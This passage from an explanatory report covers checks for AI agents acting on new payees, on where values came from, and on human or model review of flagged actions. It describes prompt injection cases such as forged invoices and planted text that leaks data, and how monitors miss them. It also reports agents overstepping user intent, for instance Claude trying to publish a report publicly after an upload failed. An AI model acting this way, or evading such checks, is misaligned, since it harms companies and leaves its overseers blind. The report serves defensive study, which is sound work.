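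Replacing the human reviewer with a language model doesn't remove this weakness, because the model may read the same excuse. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) use a language model in *Agent-Sentry* to judge doubtful actions. The model checks whether a value comes from ordinary content, such as the body of an invoice, or from a passage containing instructions. This should catch an invoice with "use this account instead" added at the end. They acknowledge that it can miss a forgery that copies the normal invoice layout and puts the thief's account number where the supplier's would normally be.

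### Asking where the recipient's details came from

The provenance of a value is its source, such as the user, a verified record or content the agent read. A provenance check identifies the source of an account number whether or not the company has paid that account before, so it can catch an attacker who has made his account look familiar.

Much recent work builds on CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025. CaMeL separates planning from the processing of outside content, so text in an email or on a web page can't rewrite the plan. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a program then carries out the plan, tracks which values depend on which others, and checks each tool call against a policy. CaMeL labels each value with the sources that influenced it and the parties allowed to read it, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026).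 A policy could, for example, stop the agent from emailing a salary file to anyone not on the file's list of permitted readers, even a firm the company writes to every week.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, argue that CaMeL and similar systems check a tool call as a whole when they should check each part. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to her boss. The page has to influence the text of the email, but it should not affect who receives it. Their system, PACT, gives each part of a tool call a role, and each role requires a minimum level of trust. Recipients, web addresses and bank accounts are "targets", while the text of a message is "content". Trusted constants rank highest in trust, followed by the user's instructions, the output of tools, and external content such as web pages.

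When the agent combines several values, PACT applies a simple rule:

trust in the result = lowest trust among the values combined

The result also keeps a record of all its sources. If the agent builds an email address from a name the user typed and a domain it found on a web page, the address is trusted only as much as the page. PACT would allow it in the text of an email but not as the recipient. The record has to last through every step of a task, or an attacker's value could lose it by passing through a harmless tool. When Fan and colleagues removed this feature in a controlled test, security fell from 100% to 80%.

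They also tried PACT on the tasks in *AgentDojo*, with 97 ordinary requests and 27 planted attacks. These are the results for the three models they consider strongest:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, PACT | Attacks that succeeded with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46% | 30% | 38% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46% | 29% | 42% | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 31% | 46% | 3 |

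PACT and CaMeL both stopped every attack on these models, but no more than three of the 27 attacks succeeded without any defence, so the test is weak evidence of how well provenance checks stop attacks. The drop in completed tasks is clearer. With GPT-4o-mini, PACT reduced the share of tasks completed from 60% to 46%, and CaMeL roughly halved it. Current models are much more capable, and the defences might reduce their task completion by less.

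Provenance checks depend on accurate labels. On 20 real tools, PACT's automatic labelling correctly identified a value's source in only 77.4% of cases, though it treats doubtful values as less trusted. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that labels like CaMeL's disappear once a value enters the model's conversation, for instance in a summary. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes cases in which CaMeL leaves a value marked as trusted although it depends on an untrusted condition. It also shows that in a multi-agent version of CaMeL, outside data can influence which branch of an approved plan the agent follows. For example, a user might tell an agent to pay whichever of two suppliers an email lists as overdue. The email's writer then decides which supplier gets paid, even though both account numbers come from the company's records.

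A label is also only as reliable as the evidence for it. *ROPE* (2026) proposes basing provenance on origins that a computer can verify, such as digital signatures and records that outsiders can't change. This would expose many impostors, but not a thief who writes from a supplier's hijacked mailbox.

### What each check misses

The table compares a newness check with a strict provenance check, which accepts a recipient only if the user or a verified record supplied it. All the labels are assumed to be correct.

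| Action | Check on newness | Check on provenance |
|---|---|---|
| The user types in a new plumber's account number and asks the agent to pay him | flag | pass |
| The agent copies Harlow's usual account number from a genuine invoice | pass | flag |
| The agent copies a thief's account number from a forged Harlow invoice | flag | flag |
| Planted text has the agent send salary records to the company's printing firm | pass | flag |
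| The user pastes in a fraudster's instructions, including his address | flag | pass |
| Planted text changes the amount that the agent sends to the right colleague | pass | pass |

The plumber and the genuine invoice are false alarms that the other check could clear. Checking provenance helps with the salary records, because the printer is a familiar recipient but an outsider suggested writing to him. Checking amounts as well as recipients could catch the wrong payment to the colleague.

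In February 2026, Anthropic tested a case like the pasted instructions in an internal exercise. A researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work, and Claude sent login details to an outside server in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so checking whether the action matched the user's request could not reveal anything unusual. *Operationalizing CaMeL* identifies the same weakness in CaMeL, which assumes that the user's first message is harmless. Anthropic concluded that only limits on outgoing traffic and on the files Claude could read would have prevented the leak. Blocking first contacts is one such limit, and would have worked if the server was unfamiliar.

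Sequeira and Iqbal combine the two kinds of check. Their system first examines the sequence of the agent's actions and the source of each value. When the result is unclear, it allows the action only if sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, have appeared in earlier harmless runs and come from a trusted source. The language model described above judges the remaining cases. The system relies partly on the agent to report its sources, but it also searches earlier outside content for each value. The search can catch an account number that came from an email but that the agent attributes to the user.

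On the researchers' own collection of runs, the system blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs, which gives a block a likelihood ratio of about 27. If one run in a thousand contained an attack, between 2% and 3% of the blocked runs would be real attacks. These results are very weak evidence about newness, because the first stage settled 96.1% of decisions and the list of earlier values settled only 0.8%.

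For invoices, the checks work better in sequence than in parallel. A strict provenance check would block nearly every invoice, since the account number normally comes from a document that an outsider wrote. PACT lets a trusted procedure approve a value for one use, and a search of the company's supplier ledger could serve as that procedure. The agent would then pay only if the number on the invoice matched a confirmed account.

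To flag salary records sent to the printer, the check needs a more detailed history. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* mentions a system called GAAP that records what an agent has disclosed across tasks. A record like this could show that the printer has often received brochures but never salaries, which would make this combination of recipient and data new.

Checking whether an account number is new, or where it came from, can't show whether an invoice is forged or is a new cleaning firm's first genuine one. Either way, the invoice contains an unknown account number supplied by an outsider. A user who remembers which firm they hired may spot an invoice from a made-up one. But if a thief has copied the real firm's invoice and changed only the account number, someone has to confirm the number with the firm.

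## Choosing what a flag does and testing whether it works

Calling a supplier to confirm an account number may take only a few minutes, but the invented company's check raises 807 flags a month, and nearly all of the calls would go to honest firms. Some flags should therefore get a response that takes less work. The company could record the action and let it through, hold it for a while, ask the user, or block it. The choice depends mainly on whether the company can undo the action and how much harm a delay would do.

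### Matching the response to the action

| First contact | Can the company undo it? | Cost of waiting | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | sometimes, if it acts fast | low for most invoices | hold it and confirm with the supplier |
| Email with nothing private in it | no, but it rarely does harm | moderate | record it |
| Email with private data | no | usually low | ask the user, or block it |
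| Web request | no, once data has left | high, because agents make so many | block it if it could carry private data, and let the agent look elsewhere |
| Login to an unfamiliar website | partly, by changing the password | low | block it until the user confirms |

Banks can sometimes stop a payment after it has left the payer's account. Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reports that the FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 fraud cases in 2025, involving $1.16 billion, and froze $679 million of it (58%). A company that learns of a forged invoice only when the real supplier complains a month later will probably recover less. Most invoices can wait a day, so holding the payment makes more sense than trying to recover it later.

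During the hold, someone has to check the payment details. The FBI and Nacha (2024) advise companies to confirm changed details through a different channel from the one used for the request. A company's records hold a phone number for an existing supplier but not for a new one. If an agent looks up a new supplier's number online, it may find the thief's instead, because J.P. Morgan warns that criminals create fake websites and search results. It's safer to get the number from the employee who hired the supplier.

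Emails are harder to undo than payments, but most first emails to strangers are harmless enquiries. The risk depends on what the email contains. A company could let an agent ask any printing firm for a quote but require approval before it sends the customer list to a new firm.

Agents make too many web requests for a person to review. An agent researching a holiday may open hundreds of pages, so it has to be able to continue after a block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that allows this for the company's coding agent. A separate model checks risky actions before they run. If it blocks one, the agent is given the reason and told to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry, so more false alarms are acceptable.

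This works for web pages because another page often has the same information. It works poorly for payments, because an invoice has only one right account, and an agent looking for another way to pay may find another wrong one. Anthropic has seen Claude respond to a failed upload to an internal drive by trying to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, which the automated check stopped. A blocked payment should therefore go straight to a person.

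The right response to a first-time login depends on how common such logins are. Most office agents rarely need to type a password into an unfamiliar website, so asking the user each time causes few interruptions. First-time logins between internal machines are much more frequent, as the Los Alamos records show, so it is better to record them all and investigate the most unusual ones.

Some actions should be blocked even when the counterparty is familiar. Claude Code's automatic mode never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave that mode or run the command himself. A company could apply the same rule to salary records, so that an agent couldn't send them even to a printing firm the company has used for years.

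### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself when the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

P(harm) × share of harm the review prevents × loss > cost of the review

Suppose a review costs $5 and stops 60% of the harm. At the invented company, about 1% of flags are right. If the possible loss is $5,000, the review is worth 0.01 × 0.6 × $5,000, or $30. If the possible loss is $200, it is worth only $1.20. The review breaks even at a possible loss of about $830, so below that amount the company would save money by letting flagged payments through.

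The loss here should be the amount the company wouldn't recover. If its bank could recover 58% of a $5,000 payment, the loss would be $2,100 and the review would be worth about $13. No invoice gives the value of leaked data, so the company has to estimate what a leak would cost it. The cost of the review should include the delay as well as the reviewer's time. Paying a stationer a day later does no harm, but an agent that waits for approval to book a flight may miss the fare.

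### Adding a second signal

The company can make better use of its reviewers by adding a second condition. For example, it could review a new counterparty only if the details came from content the agent read, such as a web page or an email. Suppose 5% of the false alarms and 75% of the correct flags meet this condition. About 40 of the 799 false alarms then remain, along with six of the eight correct flags. Of these 46 flags, 13% are correct, compared with 1% before, and reviewers get about two a day instead of 37. But the check misses four of the month's ten harmful actions instead of two.

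The 5% figure is invented, and it would be far too low for a bookkeeping agent, which gets most account numbers from invoices. The condition would help more where users normally supply new contacts' details themselves.

The company doesn't have to ignore the other 761 flags. It can apply the cost rule to each group separately, with the same $5 review that stops 60% of the harm:

| Group | Actions per month | Harmful | Chance of harm | A review pays off above a loss of |
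|---|---|---|---|---|
| New counterparty, details from content the agent read | 46 | 6 | 13% | $64 |
| New counterparty, details from elsewhere | 761 | 2 | 0.3% | $3,200 |
| Known counterparty | 9,193 | 2 | 0.02% | $38,000 |

On these numbers, even a payment to a familiar supplier is worth reviewing if it is large enough. The table assumes that large payments are no more likely to be harmful than small ones. If thieves prefer large sums, the company should start reviewing at lower amounts.

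Anthropic's automatic mode makes a very similar trade-off with real data. A fast first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage reviews only the flagged actions, reducing that share to 0.4%. But the second stage also makes the system miss more of the actions it should flag. Misses rise from 6.6% to 17% for recorded "overeager" actions by employees' agents, which went beyond what the user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% for artificial attempts to leak data.

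### Why likelihood ratios don't simply multiply

In the invented example, 75% of harmful flagged actions and 5% of harmless ones meet the second condition, a likelihood ratio of 15. Newness has a ratio of 10, so the combined ratio is 10 × 15 = 150. This raises the odds of harm from 1:999 to 150:999, which is the 13% in the table. The ratios can be multiplied because the 75% and 5% are shares of actions that the first check had already flagged.

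Multiplying the ratios fails when the two signals overlap and each was measured separately. Suppose recently registered domains appear in 40% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, a ratio of 20. Multiplying by 10 for domains new to the company gives 200, which suggests that one in six actions with both signals is harmful. But the company is unlikely to have dealt with a domain registered last week. If every recently registered domain is also new to the company, requiring both signals picks out the same actions as recent registration alone. Those are four harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones, so only 2% are harmful and the combined ratio is still 20.

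The correct rule is:

combined ratio = ratio of the first signal × ratio of the second among actions that show the first

Four of the eight correct flags involve a recent domain, as do a quarter of the false alarms, so the second ratio is 50% divided by 25%, or 2. Multiplying 10 by 2 gives the correct 20. A forged invoice can produce several overlapping signals, because one new domain makes the sender's address, the domain and the website all unfamiliar. Multiplying their ratios as if the signals were independent will make the score much too high.

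### How much harm reviewers actually stop

The 60% in the cost rule is easy to overestimate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic suggests that many users approve permissions by reflex.

The 3% isn't proof of that. If only 1% of flagged actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99%. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, rather than because it is unsafe.

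An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If a review stops 13.6% of harm, the review in the invented $5,000 example is worth $6.80 instead of $30. At 5% it is worth $2.50, half its cost.

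The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts. Other studies found better results, but still many errors. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The 34 who decided on each action individually allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. Their decisions varied greatly with the action: 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, 35% allowed the assistant to buy travel insurance, and 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

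Reducing the number of prompts doesn't guarantee better decisions. Yan had another group set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules and saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. People who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see those prompts, so the groups aren't directly comparable. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that the system was already protecting them.

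Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found something similar with security warnings in *Are You Sure?*. Their 303 participants worked with an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. People who saw warnings but didn't notice the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful system.

Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

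### Making a flag easy to judge

The information a reviewer sees can matter a great deal. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 people 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but planted text makes it put the full invoice data in the attachment. The auditor is an approved recipient, so a check for new recipients wouldn't flag the email.

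| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The advantage of the last display over the plain log could be due to chance.

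Even with the best display, reviewers refused 14% of harmless requests. At these error rates, the invented company's reviewers would refuse about six harmful actions and 113 harmless ones among the original 807 flags. Among the 46 flags left after the second condition, they would refuse between four and five harmful actions and about six harmless ones. The cost rule should therefore include the cost of wrongly refusing a payment, and that cost is another reason to send reviewers fewer and better flags. Real reviewers might also miss more harm than these participants did, since half of the requests in the study were harmful.

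Li and colleagues show that a warning helps most when the user can check it quickly. When people saw only a notice at the start, 8.6% noticed anything suspicious, compared with 25% when an alert interrupted their work. The alert raised the share from 10% to 50% in a web search task, where checking was easy, but only from 9% to 15% in an email task, which took more careful checking. An alert about a changed bank account should therefore include the supplier's phone number from the company's records, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for it.

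Companies can also ask for approval of a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that do this instead of prompting at each step. For the forty invoices, the agent could read them all first and present the payment run for a single approval, with the one new account listed above the thirty-nine known ones. This works only if the agent knows the recipients before it starts. If it finds a new account halfway through a task, someone has to approve that step separately.

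### Letting a model review the flags

Claude Code's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and its block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Automated checkers do much worse when nobody has told them what the agent may do. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting another person's files, and the checker approves. The three checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions outside the permitted scope.

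Almost all of these actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added the rules to the request and resubmitted the same actions, misses fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer permitted actions. Stronger models didn't reliably help; one missed far fewer actions, but only because it refused to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block.

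For first contacts, the missing rule might be that the agent may pay only confirmed accounts, or that it may email new prospects but never send them attachments. Ordinary code can enforce rules this simple. A model is more useful for judging whether an unusual recipient fits the user's request, but it must be given the written rules to do so.

Claude Code's checker missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment and 54% of the out-of-scope actions in the study by Yang and colleagues, though the 54% comes from only 24 actions. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, while the out-of-scope deletions looked like ordinary work, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing which harmful actions the testers used.

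### Replaying old logs

The easiest test is to run the check on past actions and count the flags. Before starting, the company should set the identity key, the reference history and any threshold, and decide how many flags a day it can accept. It should then replay the actions in the order they happened, using only the history available at the time of each action. Otherwise the check will treat a supplier's first invoice as familiar because later ones are already in the history.

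Anthropic measured its 0.4% false alarm rate on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, so about 40 harmless actions triggered a block. A company should calculate the rate separately for each kind of agent, because an average would hide the difference between bookkeeping and sales agents. It should also review the flagged actions before calling them false alarms, since old logs may contain fraud that nobody noticed.

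A company that uses a score can raise its threshold if it gets more flags than its alert budget allows. Abbasi and colleagues warn that this makes the workload manageable again but doesn't improve the ranking. When they reset a detector's threshold for an unfamiliar kind of work, false alarms fell, but the detector then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks.

A replay can't show what the agent would have done after a block, so Yang and colleagues also had the agents repeat the full tasks, with the rules now stated in the request. The agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 reruns. Clear instructions can prevent some flags, at least when no attacker is interfering.

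### Running harmful tasks

Old logs usually contain too few known harmful actions to measure how many a flag misses. The next step is to give the agent tasks that are expected to lead to harm, in a copy of its environment that no money or data can leave. Some tasks should contain planted instructions, such as a web page with a request for the customer list. Others should contain no attack, because agents can also cause harm without one. In *SEAM* (2026), agents running on DeepSeek models went through with a harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs, although a page they had already loaded contained the fact that made it harmful.

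The test tasks should include familiar counterparties as well as new ones. For example, an attacker might use a supplier's hijacked mailbox or an account on a file-sharing site that the company already uses. The check will miss some of these attacks by design, and the company needs to know how many. Testers should report results for each type of harm separately, because the overall miss rate depends on the mix of harms they chose.

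A run provides no evidence about the check if the agent ignores the attack. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in automatic mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without the check, so the test provides little evidence of what the check added. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Codex's automatic review, so they provide much better evidence about OpenAI's check.

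One way around the problem is to insert harmful actions into recorded sessions and see whether the check flags them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's check this way. Anthropic improved the check using some of the attacks, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Unless some attacks are kept back, a developer can fix the check for the known examples and leave it weak against new ones.

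### How many trials are enough

Suppose the check catches the harmful action in all 30 trials. Its true miss rate could still be about 10%. If it were exactly 10%, the chance of 30 catches in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so such a result would be unlucky for the tester but not extraordinary. The usual shortcut is the *rule of three*:

highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 / number of trials without a miss

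The rule of three approximates the solution to (1 − miss rate)ⁿ = 0.05, where n is the number of trials. For 30 trials, the rule gives 10% and the exact answer is 9.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a company would need about 300 trials without a miss.

The rule works only if the trials are independent. For a check that uses only the account number, thirty rewordings of the same forged invoice are close to a single trial. In the Trajectory Labs test, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.4% if all 720 attempts are independent. If the ten runs of each scenario nearly always turn out the same way, the effective number is closer to 72 and the limit is about 4%. Neither limit covers kinds of attack that weren't tested.

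Small tests give imprecise miss rates even when they find misses. Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 overeager actions, of which the check missed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

### Trying it on live work

A live trial should begin with the check recording its flags without acting on them. This shows whether the number of flags matches the replay, since it may differ if the agent's work has changed. The company can then let the check act on a random share of tasks and compare delays, complaints and abandoned work between those tasks and the rest. High-risk payments should keep their existing controls throughout the trial.

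The trial is unlikely to show whether the check reduces losses, because the invented company has only ten harmful actions a month, too few for a quick comparison. Inspecting a random sample of 500 unflagged actions would usually reveal no misses either, because only two of the company's 9,193 unflagged actions are harmful.

Reviewers are easier to test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving them planted proposals that contain a serious error and setting the system to block the action before it takes effect. Six planted proposals a month would provide 30 trials in five months. If reviewers caught 18 of them, the company would have some basis for the 60% in its cost rule. Too many planted proposals would make reviewers unusually alert, so these should be a small share of the flags.

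### Signs that a check is failing

Approving nearly every flagged action is a warning sign only if more than a few of those actions are harmful. If 1% are harmful, reviewers who approve 99% could be judging every action correctly. If 13% are harmful, reviewers with the same approval rate are letting most of the harmful actions through. The company should compare the approval rate with the share of flagged actions it expects to be harmful, and with the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

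Shrinking review times are another sign, but the company should measure how long a reviewer has the flagged action open, excluding the time it waits in the queue. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time between an agent submitting code and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments per review fell by 22% over the same reviews, so the code was probably waiting longer in the queue while people spent less time reading it. The agents' code may also have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

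Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent and were often highly confident while missing hidden defects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a redesigned display of an agent's steps made users more confident, especially when they were wrong.

Changes in the number of flags can also reveal a problem. If flags disappear while the agent's work stays the same, someone may have added a broad exception, or the system may be adding counterparties to its history too easily. Use of permission rules in Claude Code is growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, which is the kind of trend to watch for.

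Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person examine long runs of approvals. Both are sensible, but neither reduces the number of false alarms. If reviewers start missing planted thefts, the company should first look for false alarms it can prevent, such as a flag that keeps recurring because nobody has confirmed a supplier's account.
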